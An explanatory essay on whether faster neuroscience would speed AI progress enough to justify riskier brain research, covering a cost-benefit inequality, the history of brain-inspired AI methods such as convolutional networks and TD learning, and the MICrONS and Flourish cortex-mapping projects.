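# Would faster neuroscience speed up AI enough to justify riskier research?

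## What the argument claims and what it would take to be right

Neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) have influenced each other since the 1940s, and some people use this connection to argue for riskier brain research. In its simplest form, their argument is that the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so understanding it would let people build intelligent machines sooner. Because such machines would be very valuable, they conclude that society should accept more risk in brain research than it otherwise would.

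The opening premise has well-placed defenders. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes NeuroAI, the research field that works between neuroscience and AI in both directions, as resting on the expectation that a better understanding of neural computation will set off the next revolution in AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, restate the case after a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. They name three weaknesses of current AI that they doubt more computing power will cure: clumsiness in the physical world, an inability to go on learning after training ends, and a huge appetite for energy and data. A reader could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion about risk, because several further claims lie between the two. Written out, the chain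 is:

1. Knowledge of the brain speeds the design of intelligent systems.
2. The speed-up is large.
3. Earlier arrival is good, or else the research improves the order in which technologies arrive.
4. The gain exceeds the added risk.
5. Someone (a funder, a regulator, a laboratory) can act on this and actually obtain the gain.

"Speed-up" here means how many days or years sooner an AI capability arrives because of a piece of research. The claims can fail separately. If a decade of brain mapping brought some capability forward by a week, knowledge of the brain would have sped up AI, but probably not enough to justify riskier research.

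### Neurons, synapses and learning algorithms

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when enough signals arrive close together in time. The spike travels to synapses, junctions where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much of what an animal learns seems to be stored in those changes. A connectome is a map of the neurons in part or all of a nervous system and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the making of such maps. Zador and colleagues put the connectome of the fruit fly's brain at roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

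Most current AI runs on artificial neural networks, which borrow this scheme loosely. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes on a result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these numbers weights and describe training as the repeated adjustment of the weights on the basis of examples. A learning algorithm is the rule for the adjustment. One of the oldest, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s for a machine called the perceptron, fits on a line:

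new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η · (t − y) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one of the unit's inputs, wᵢ is the weight on that input, y is the unit's output, t is the correct answer, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. When the output is right, t − y is zero and the weights stay the same. When the output is too low, the weights on the active inputs go up a little, so the same inputs will produce a higher output next time.

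Neuroscientists have not settled which learning rules the brain uses, and they can't simply read them off a connectome, which records the results of growth and learning in one animal at one moment. Zador and colleagues concede that a connectome produces no behaviour by itself, though combined with recordings of live activity it can narrow down how a circuit works. A map of the wiring may therefore be of very different use to AI developers than knowledge of the learning algorithm.

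### How knowledge of the brain could help

Most obviously, engineers can borrow an algorithm. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes what the eye sees in successive stages, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used that arrangement in convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. Zador and colleagues hope engineers can borrow more algorithms from the brain. One of their candidates is the division of labour between the hippocampus, which stores single episodes after one or a few exposures, and the neocortex, which slowly extracts regularities across many episodes. During sleep the hippocampus replays recent episodes, and the memories gradually pass into the cortex. An AI system built this way might keep learning while in use without overwriting what it had already learned.

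Brains could also inspire hardware that is cheaper to run. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and spends far more energy moving data between them than on arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in silicon, avoid much of that data movement. Intel's Loihi 2, for instance, computes only when a spike arrives. The savings are substantial for some workloads, according to Zador and colleagues, but wider use will require algorithms written for such chips from the start. Cheaper hardware would speed up AI progress indirectly, because developers could do more training on the same budget.

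Then there is the bare fact that brains exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the point in The Conversation in 2014: the human brain is an actual example of a generally intelligent system, so one obvious plan is to find out how it does the trick. Even someone who never finds out learns that the thing is possible, and roughly how little it can cost. Zador and colleagues set the 50 gigawatt-hours or so that it takes to train a frontier language model beside the 20 watts on which a brain runs. One of those figures is an amount of energy and the other a rate, so a conversion helps. Twenty watts over twenty years of growing up comes to about 3.5 megawatt-hours, some 14,000 times less than the training run. (The comparison flatters the brain somewhat, since it leaves out the evolution that gave the infant a well-organised brain to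 begin with.)

The most literal way to use the brain in building AI is to copy one. A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as its owner would, including over long periods. Bostrom's outline in The Conversation is to preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph the slices through an array of microscopes, trace the connections with software, add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole on a very large computer. He thought this would demand extremely sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. The obstacles therefore differ from those of ordinary AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats emulation as a separate route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work,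 and notes that progress or stagnation in deep learning may not carry over evenly to emulation.

Copying a brain here means emulating it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, from a simulation, which need only match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

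There are many possibilities between borrowing one algorithm from the brain and copying a whole brain. A partial brain emulation is a program, or the knowledge needed to write one, that reproduces some of what makes a brain capable but not the whole brain. Neuromorphic AI is built on principles copied from the brain but is not a copy of any one brain. Despite its name, it can run on ordinary chips. The boundaries matter because people who build more powerful AI may use findings that others obtained for medicine or emulation. This is usually called capability spillover.

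### Two meanings of "riskier research"

Research can be risky for everyone, including people who have never heard of the laboratory doing it. Suppose a laboratory published a learning algorithm from the cortex that made AGI easy to build while nobody knew how to align such a system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Those intentions may differ, and Bengio and colleagues also note that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A badly aligned AGI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

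Research can also be risky for its own subjects. Implanting electrodes in a volunteer's brain to record from single neurons can cause bleeding and infection. If the trial goes badly, the harm is limited to the people who enrolled.

American rules separate the risks to a study's subjects from the risks of applying its findings. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out what an institutional review board, the committee that approves studies on human subjects, must find before it approves one. Risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to those subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge among the risks. A board reviewing the electrode trial would therefore weigh the chance of a haemorrhage,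 but not what AI companies might later do with the recordings. This is somewhat lopsided, because the board counts the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour but ignores the dangers of its later use.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the department, recommends in *The protection of non-subjects from research harm* that boards also identify and reduce the risks to which research is likely to expose living people outside the study. That would clearly cover a family member who might catch an infection from a participant, but it is much narrower than a duty to consider how a discovery might affect the world.

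### Faster, or in a different order

Speeding everything up is different from changing which technology comes first. Let T_A be the date AGI arrives and T_S the date a reliable method for aligning it arrives. If T_S is later than T_A, there is a dangerous interval of length T_S − T_A. Research that brings both dates forward by a year doesn't change the interval's length, though it may still matter because laws and institutions will have had a year less to prepare. Research that brings only one date forward shortens the interval if that date is T_S and lengthens it if it is T_A.

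Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies and slowing down risk-increasing ones to change the order in which they arrive. Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes a formulation by Bostrom that centres the policy on technologies that affect existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from a milder and more familiar precedent, climate policy, in which governments have sped up low-emission technologies. The Oxford working-paper version of *Differential technology development* distinguishes technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies from those that replace a dangerous technology with a safer substitute. Brain research might conceivably supply the first kind, through a better understanding of human motives that helps with alignment, or the second, through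 an emulated person in place of an alien machine, but it might equally supply the dangerous technology itself.

This is why the third claim in the chain has two halves. Someone who thinks AGI should come as soon as possible only has to show that brain research speeds it up, while someone who fears AGI can still favour the research but has to show that it speeds up the right thing. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the second position. It treats the earlier arrival of transformative AI as a possible downside of emulation research, and leaves open whether anyone should accelerate the work.

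### The test

The claims about size, value and risk fit into one inequality. Riskier research is justified when

v·Δt + B > Δp·L

where Δt is the time gained, v the value of a year gained, B the direct benefits of the research such as new medicine, Δp the added chance of catastrophe, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The right-hand side follows the usual definition of risk, which Bengio and colleagues also use, as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. All the products have to be in the same unit, whether lives, money or something more abstract, and each letter conceals a good deal.

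Δt depends on what happens outside neuroscience. If AI developers reach a capability another way before the neuroscience is ready, the speed-up for that capability is zero. Zador and colleagues say that their programme will be needed whether the current approach to AI stalls in three years or in fifteen, but Δt would be very different in those two cases. Δt is also an average over outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of gaining two years, with no gain otherwise, counts as about ten weeks.

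The value of a year, v, can be negative, and it depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so cures that arrive in time to help people now alive weigh heavily. An impersonal view also counts possible future lives, which can make L enormous. B is easy to overstate. It should include only the medical benefit that the riskier research adds over a safer version. If a safer study would have found the same epilepsy treatment, that treatment doesn't count toward B.

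Δp can be negative too, if the research makes catastrophe less likely. Its worst complication, though, is that it need not be independent of Δt. Faster progress in AI can leave less time for work on alignment, so the speed-up may itself raise the risk. A crude way to write this is

Δp = Δp₀ + s·Δt

where Δp₀ is the danger that the research adds apart from any speed-up, and s is the extra chance of catastrophe for each year by which AI arrives earlier. Put this into the test and collect the terms in Δt:

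(v − s·L)·Δt + B > Δp₀·L

A bigger speed-up strengthens the argument only if v is greater than s·L. If v is smaller, proving that neuroscience would bring AGI forward by ten years would weaken the case for riskier research. The value of s is disputed and could be negative, because waiting for advanced AI leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that the AI might have averted. There is also little reason to think that s stays the same from year to year.

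The same form applies to research that endangers its participants. Δp is then the added chance of injury to a participant, L is the injury, and the products add up over all participants. A favourable sum is not enough to justify the research, because the HHS text requires informed consent separately from weighing risks and benefits.

The inequality also has no variable for the decision-maker's influence. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and that the number probably stays below 5,000 even with neighbouring specialties included. One funder could noticeably change the pace of so small a field. But Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the same few hundred researchers as scattered across separate academic laboratories, which makes it harder for anyone to steer them or control where their results go.

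The ideas deep learning took from neuroscience and the two searches for the cortex's algorithm bear on Δt. The proposal to build emulations first, the worry about partial emulations and the mapping of innate drives bear mainly on Δp, through the order in which advances arrive. Models of delay compare v with Δp·L. The review of brain research concerns B and the risk to subjects, and pathogen policy concerns Δp·L where the danger falls on everyone and a public body has to decide.

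## What deep learning took from neuroscience

Deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, is the branch of AI whose debt to neuroscience should be easiest to trace, since even its vocabulary comes from the brain. People who know both fields still disagree about the size of the debt. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review from the AI company DeepMind, find roots in brain research both for deep learning and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, goes over some of the same examples and concludes that AI researchers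 took loose inspiration from the brain while ideas mostly travelled the other way. (A centre for research on brains and machines funded Gershman, so he was hardly arguing in his own financial interest.)

A finding about the brain can't have inspired an algorithm that already existed, so the dates are a good place to start.

### The artificial neuron and the convolutional network

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943. A unit in the model fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, and small networks of these units can compute logical functions. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two computes logical AND, because it fires only when both inputs are active. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. Rosenblatt's perceptron added learning in 1958.

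Nobody in this dispute denies that the idea behind deep learning came from the brain, though it took very little neuroscience. Zador and colleagues say the computer itself was also influenced by neuroscience, because John von Neumann drew on what people knew of the brain in the 1940s for the design that most computers still follow. NeuroAI researchers now blame that design, which keeps memory separate from the processor, for AI's high energy use.

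Convolutional networks are the best example of what deep learning owes to laboratory neuroscience. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they called simple each respond to light in one small region of the retina, the cell's receptive field, which usually has an excitatory part flanked by inhibitory parts. Fukushima openly drew on these recordings when he built a network called the neocognitron in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and his co-workers trained a practical version to read handwritten digits. Hassabis and colleagues also trace smaller parts of modern convolutional networks to such recordings, including pooling, in which a unit passes on only the largest of several neighbouring signals.

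Gershman's objection concerns what the engineers changed. A convolutional network repeats a unit with exactly the same receptive field at every position in the image, and learning changes the weights for all positions at once (Sinz, 2019). This greatly reduces the number of separate weights. For example, a layer that applies a 5-by-5-pixel window to a 28-by-28-pixel image has 576 possible window positions, so it would need 14,400 weights if each position had its own, but it needs only 25 if all positions share them.

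The assumption that made the networks practical is false of the visual cortex, and there was already evidence against it when Fukushima adopted it. Gershman points out that in the 1959 study the receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, many were lopsided, and thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye while nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel showed that the fields also grow with distance from the centre of gaze.

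This makes it doubtful that more exact knowledge of the visual cortex in 1980 would have produced better networks, and such knowledge might even have discouraged engineers from sharing weights. But Fukushima did take local receptive fields and the succession of stages from the cortex, and engineers can copy some of its features without copying the rest.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

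The history of reinforcement learning is more complicated. An agent that earns a reward at the end of a long sequence has to work out which of its earlier situations were promising. If it waits until the end to learn, it must remember everything that happened along the way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began working on this problem around 1980, and in 1988 Sutton explained the logic of their solution, temporal-difference (TD) learning. The learner compares each prediction with the next one and treats the difference as an error.

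Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the thing to be predicted as

V(t) = E[r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …]

where r(t) is the reward at time t, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By this definition V(t) must equal the expected value of r(t) + γ·V(t+1). A learner whose estimates V̂ break that rule has made a mistake, and the size of the mistake is the TD error:

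δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

The learner knows every term one step later, so it needn't wait for the end of the sequence.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits, and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. In this example, γ is 1, all predictions start at zero, and the learner corrects each prediction by the whole error. (Real learners take smaller steps, which blurs the pattern.) On the first trial the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction at the juice step rises to 1. On the second trial the juice produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, but at the pause the next prediction is higher than the current one, so the error there is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error moves back one step per trial until it reaches the moment before the light, where it stays because the monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

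| Trial | Just before the light | Light | Pause | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (no juice) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys look much like parts of this table. These neurons are in the midbrain and send their output to large parts of the brain. A monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared, and then received juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice, as in trial 1. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light went on and did not respond to the juice, as in trial 4. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, even though this was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time. Schultz and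 colleagues concluded that the neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted.

This discovery is usually dated to 1997, but the algorithm came before even the recordings behind it, which appeared between 1990 and 1993. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) proposed, as an explanation for those recordings, that rises and falls in dopamine carry prediction errors. The 1997 article then brought the theory and recordings together for a wide audience.

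Neuroscience gained a great deal from the match. Researchers already knew that dopamine had something to do with reward, because rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine neurons and learn more slowly under drugs that block dopamine. TD learning suggested what quantity these neurons might be computing and gave researchers predictions to check. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, followed the neurons while monkeys were learning and found that their activity tracked the prediction error. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected the initial study of the idea seven times.

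It is harder to say what AI gained. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if a known algorithm turns up in the brain, engineers have good reason to persist with it even when its results disappoint. Gershman accepts a weaker version, which he calls convergence. He thinks a match with the brain is a useful clue when the usual tests can't distinguish between two algorithms. The two sides are fairly close, and the reasoning seems sound. But neither gives an example of a reinforcement-learning project that would have ended, or started years later, without the dopamine results.

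Researchers disagree about how much TD learning owes to data on animal behaviour. Schultz and colleagues say that such data originally inspired it. Hassabis and colleagues single out second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a light means food comes to value a sound that predicts only the light. Gershman argues that the data were not enough to suggest the algorithm, because Sutton and Barto had largely the same experiments to go on when they wrote about conditioning in 1981 and 1990, but used TD learning only in the later work. He thinks the progress in between came from working out what problem a reward-seeking machine has to solve.

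Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience and Gershman keeps the two apart. The distinction matters a lot for the argument about risk, because conditioning experiments need only an animal, a light and some food. Even if TD learning came entirely from those experiments, that wouldn't show that AI would gain from implanting more electrodes or mapping more cortex.

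### Replay, attention and the advances without a neural source

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games from pixels. Successive moments of play are so similar that learning from them in order makes the network unstable, so the program stored past moments and trained on samples from the store. This technique is called experience replay, and Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory directly inspired it. The store corresponds to the hippocampus, which replays recent episodes to the cortex.

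But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992. Hassabis and colleagues cite a 1995 statement of the theory, and the earliest recordings of replay they cite are from 1996. Older ideas about the hippocampus possibly influenced Lin, but it is more likely that neuroscience encouraged DeepMind's researchers to take up an existing technique. Hassabis and colleagues worked at DeepMind, so their review is good evidence of that encouragement.

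Their best recent example is probably elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 algorithm from DeepMind. A neural network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it learned from the first. Microscope studies of living animals had shown that when an animal learns, some of the small spines that carry its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, and that erasing them makes the animal forget. The algorithm imitates this by making each weight harder to change the more it mattered for the old task. In this case, a specific neural finding did come before a specific algorithm. But the algorithm hasn't solved the problem. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones is still a problem for every current approach.

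Attention is a weaker case. Early attention models in AI did resemble the eye, taking a series of glimpses at parts of an image. Today's language models do something different. For each word, the model computes a weighted average over the other words it can access, with the weights depending on how well the words match. For a passage of 1,000 words, it can make up to a million comparisons per layer in parallel. An animal looks at one thing because it can't look at everything, so the two kinds of attention share mostly a name. In 2023, Zador and colleagues wrote that attention in the brain had "loosely inspired" such networks. The 2026 workshop paper listed attention among insights that came from specific neuroscience findings, but didn't explain what had changed since 2023.

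Several of the advances that made modern AI possible have no evident source in the brain. Backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with several layers, uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output and calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw its importance, but this shows a contribution from people in those fields more than from their findings. Residual connections, from 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so that a layer computes x + f(x) and useful signals survive through a hundred layers. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, dropped the loops of earlier language networks so that it could process a whole passage in parallel during training. The cortex is full of such loops, so AI improved here by becoming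 less like the brain. Scaling laws, from 2020, are curves that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow.

Zador and colleagues open the workshop paper by claiming that the major leaps in AI share an origin in neuroscience. That claim is very hard to defend if those leaps include the transformer and scaling laws.

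### A number for neuroscience's share

A 2026 memo on whole brain emulation, posted on the internet forum LessWrong, tried to estimate how much deep learning took from neuroscience. Its author wrote it with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the appendices, including the one with the estimate, as mostly Claude's writing. That is a reason to check the calculation, which is simple enough for readers to follow.

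The appendix sorts twenty innovations by their link to neuroscience. Two have a strong link: the neural network itself and the convolutional network. Five have a weak one: TD learning, recurrent networks, experience replay, the rectified linear unit (a simple rule for a unit's output) and attention. The other thirteen have none. From this list, the author estimates neuroscience's share of AI progress at about 20% over the whole history, on a generous count, and about 5% over the past fifteen years, with almost none in the last five. The memo's mean estimate for the future is 3%, and its most likely value is zero.

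The percentages depend on how much credit a weak link to neuroscience gets, which the memo doesn't specify. If weak links get no credit, the figures are 10% for the whole period and 0% since 2011. With a third of the credit they are 18% and 5%, close to the published figures, and with full credit they are 35% and 15%. Some of the classifications are also disputable. The thirteen entries classed as having no link include dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, but Hassabis and colleagues say that the randomness of real neurons motivated it. The thirteen also include reinforcement learning from human feedback, although Sutton and Barto founded reinforcement learning with animal learning in mind.

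A more serious problem is that the count gives every innovation equal weight. The list includes Adam, a method for choosing the size of each training step. If Adam had not been invented, engineers would have used another method and probably lost a little time, but most of the list would not exist without the artificial neuron. Weighting the count by importance might therefore credit neuroscience with far more than 20% of the history, though nearly all of the extra credit would go to the artificial neuron, an idea from the 1940s.

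A list of ideas that came from neuroscience doesn't show how much they sped up AI, because that depends on when each capability would have arrived without them. Convolutional networks are the strongest example of a debt to neuroscience. LeCun had a working one in 1989, but such networks took over computer vision only after 2012, once there was enough computing power and data. If nobody had studied the visual cortex and engineers had come up with the design ten years later, the 2012 breakthrough might have happened at about the same time. It might also have happened later, since people spent some of those years improving the networks. Neuroscience could therefore have brought the breakthrough forward by anything from nothing to several years.

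The memo also uses spending as evidence. The world spends perhaps $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2–4 billion on basic neuroscience relevant to computation, a ratio of around 2%. The author reasons that if neuroscience contributed much more to AI than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because neuroscientists publish their results, so a company and its competitors can all use them without having funded them. Companies would therefore underfund neuroscience even if it were very valuable to AI. The author concedes that short time horizons could also lead companies to underfund it, but doubts that they explain so large a gap.

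A mean of 3% with a most likely value of zero implies that the contribution is probably nothing, with a small chance of being large. A 10% chance of a 30% contribution, for example, would have the same mean. The memo considers a similar case, with a 20% chance each decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, which the memo describes as generous.

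If all relevant neuroscience supplies 3% of the pace of AI progress, a capability due in ten years would take about four months longer without it. At 10%, the delay would be a little over a year. The record is too thin to choose between these figures, though it is evidence against a much larger share in the recent past. Both figures cover the entire field, so any single programme, such as the brain emulation investment this memo assesses later, would account for only part of the effect.

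### The case that the brain has more to offer

Past rates of borrowing from neuroscience may be a poor guide if AI researchers stopped looking there. Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that the ideas AI borrows from neuroscience are often decades old, and that the two fields now exchange ideas far less than they used to, even though large research programmes have greatly increased what neuroscientists know. On this reading, the memo's list has no entries for the last five years because AI researchers neglected neuroscience.

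The National Science Foundation's workshop of August 2025 turned this into a research programme. Neuroscientists can now record from tens of thousands of cells at once in a moving animal and switch chosen types of cell on and off with light. In the workshop's preprint, Zador and colleagues argue that such tools could help close the three gaps they identify in AI: physical action, brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. In late 2026, each gap looks somewhat different from the preprint's description.

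The preprint's claim about physical action is too sweeping. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, so AI can interact with the physical world in some form. The preprint's harder example is a robot that makes an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to the preprint, no existing system could do that as of April 2026. Driverless taxis don't contradict this, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things.

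However, much of what they suggest borrowing is knowledge about bodies. They want engineers to design body and controller together, as evolution did, with springy limbs that store energy and fingertips as rich in sensors as human ones, which have about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. They also propose fleets of robots that pool their experience, which have no obvious counterpart in a single brain.

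AI has also advanced in a different order from the one the programme predicted. In 2023 Zador and colleagues expected that most of the work of building general AI would be matching the senses and movements of animals, and that reaching human-level intelligence from there would be a considerably smaller step. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass by building a dam as a real beaver does. Language models have since become fluent at writing, programming and professional examinations without passing any such test. A lack of physical experience may eventually limit them, as the workshop report suggests, but it hasn't held them back so far.

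The claim about learning holds up better. A deployed language model's weights generally stay fixed until its developer trains an update. Models can search documents, use tools and process millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the preprint correctly treats these as workarounds, because none of them changes the weights. A good enough workaround can still make this limitation matter less. A model that keeps notes and rereads them the next day has not learned in the biological sense, but keeping notes may be enough for many office jobs.

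Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) makes the contrast with people less stark. The researchers studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They found a trade-off between flexibility and retention in both people and machines: the harder it was for the AI to get a task right, the more likely it was to remember the task later. Frank, one of the researchers, says that errors prompt the human brain to update long-term memory, while tasks learned in context without errors leave it largely unchanged. So AI already has a fast and a slow way of learning, but it lacks a reliable way to transfer what it learns from the first to the second during use. Neuroscientists attribute that transfer in the brain to hippocampal replay. Of the three gaps, this is the one where a finding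 about the brain could most plausibly become an algorithm.

Energy use has risen rather than fallen. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours according to the 2023 paper, and the workshop's estimate for a frontier model in 2026 is about 50,000. But a developer trains a model once and then runs many copies. Spread over 100 million users, 50,000 megawatt-hours is half a kilowatt-hour each, about what a brain uses in a day, not counting the electricity for running the model. Companies have so far been willing to pay, and the expense limits who can build such models more than it limits what the models can do.

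Engineers have also found their own ways to reduce computation. The preprint contrasts transformers, which use all their parameters at every step, with the brain, where only about one neuron in a thousand is active at any moment. Many large language models now use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some parts of the network for each token, and the LessWrong memo lists it among the innovations without a neural source. Gershman once suggested to the directors of a new Harvard institute that, if they were serious about biologically inspired AI, they should cap its computing at the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't adopt the idea.

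The gap in data between children and language models is as wide as ever. A child learns what a dog is from a handful of examples, while language models train on something like the whole internet. It is less clear that knowing more about the brain would close this gap. Zador and colleagues themselves attribute part of the child's advantage to a head start from evolution.

Timing also counts against the programme. The preprint estimates that a coarse model of a mouse brain is feasible within five years and a working digital twin of the human brain in twenty. It presents such a twin as a source of design principles that nobody can currently derive any other way. If AI developers reach general intelligence before the mid-2040s, those principles will come too late to speed it up.

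Gershman also doubts that better instruments will supply the ideas. Neuroscientists took information theory and Fourier analysis from engineering and mathematics, not from watching neurons, and then saw neural activity in a new way. He cites evidence from the visual cortex, which ought to be the easiest part of the brain for AI to learn from. Models based on Hubel and Wiesel's account explain surprisingly little of what the cells there do, and newer deep networks do only slightly better than an untrained network. He allows that there may well be valuable things left to learn from the visual cortex, but argues that if recording its activity were enough to reveal them, someone would have found them long ago. Projects such as MICrONS and Flourish, which set out to extract the cortex's algorithm from large amounts of data, directly test whether he is right.

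## Two searches for the cortex's algorithm: MICrONS and Flourish

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was a US government programme that mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex to find better algorithms for machine learning. Flourish, a company that started in 2025, is looking for the cortex's algorithm with $500 million from private investors. MICrONS has ended and its researchers have published their data, so we can ask what AI has gained from it, but so far we can judge Flourish only by its plans.

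### Why a small piece of cortex might be enough

The cortex is the brain's layered outer sheet of neurons, and people depend on it for perception, planning and language. A cubic millimetre is less than a millionth of a human brain, so mapping one helps AI only if its circuits are typical of the rest.

There is some evidence that different areas of the cortex run the same algorithm. Under a microscope, most of the cortex looks much the same, with about six layers, similar types of cell in each layer and similar connections between the layers. In 1957 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The cells along each path responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. When he moved the electrode sideways, the kind of touch that cells responded to could change abruptly. He concluded that the cortex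 consists of vertical columns of cells that work together, and in 1978 he proposed that all columns perform essentially the same operation. On this hypothesis, the visual and auditory cortex do different jobs only because they receive different signals.

Experiments on ferrets later gave the idea some support. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. If Mountcastle was right, evolution made mammals cleverer largely by adding columns, and an engineer who understood one column could do the same in software.

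The main doubt is that similar-looking tissue can do different things. Columns also vary more, and are less well understood, than the hypothesis suggests. In 2005 the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed half a century of research on columns and concluded that nobody had found what they are for. For example, some squirrel monkeys have clear columns of cells that respond more to one eye and others don't, with no known difference in how well they see. In the visual cortex of mice, which MICrONS studied, cells that respond most to lines at different angles are mostly mixed together, whereas in cats and monkeys they are arranged in orderly columns.

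The MICrONS data add a little to the doubt. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) mentions companion studies that found different populations of excitatory cells in even neighbouring visual areas. The MICrONS researchers' "column" is a block 100 micrometres square that they marked off themselves, and they don't claim that the mouse's brain has a boundary there.

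The common operation might also be too general to be very useful. All the programs on a laptop run on the same processor, but a perfect diagram of it would not explain how a chess program chooses its moves. AI also already has a general design in the transformer, a stack of nearly identical blocks that developers train on text, images or sound with few changes. An algorithm from the cortex would therefore have to offer something besides generality, such as learning from less data or running on less power.

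### What IARPA wanted

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the American intelligence agencies. It called for proposals in January 2015, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artificial intelligence and new levels of machine learning* (2015). In IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, the programme's web page, the agency promised to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". It hoped for programs that could learn from a single example, sort unlabelled data into groups and pick out the parts of a scene, all with something like human skill. (IARPA wrote of algorithms in the plural, so it was not committed to there being only one. But it would have made little sense to map so small a volume unless its circuits were fairly typical.)

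Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories were to check whether the work had succeeded. In one planned test, described in Sandia Lab News (2016), they would show an algorithm one example of a class of computer-generated objects and have it find the other members among thousands of images. They would also give the images to people to confirm that people sorted them as expected.

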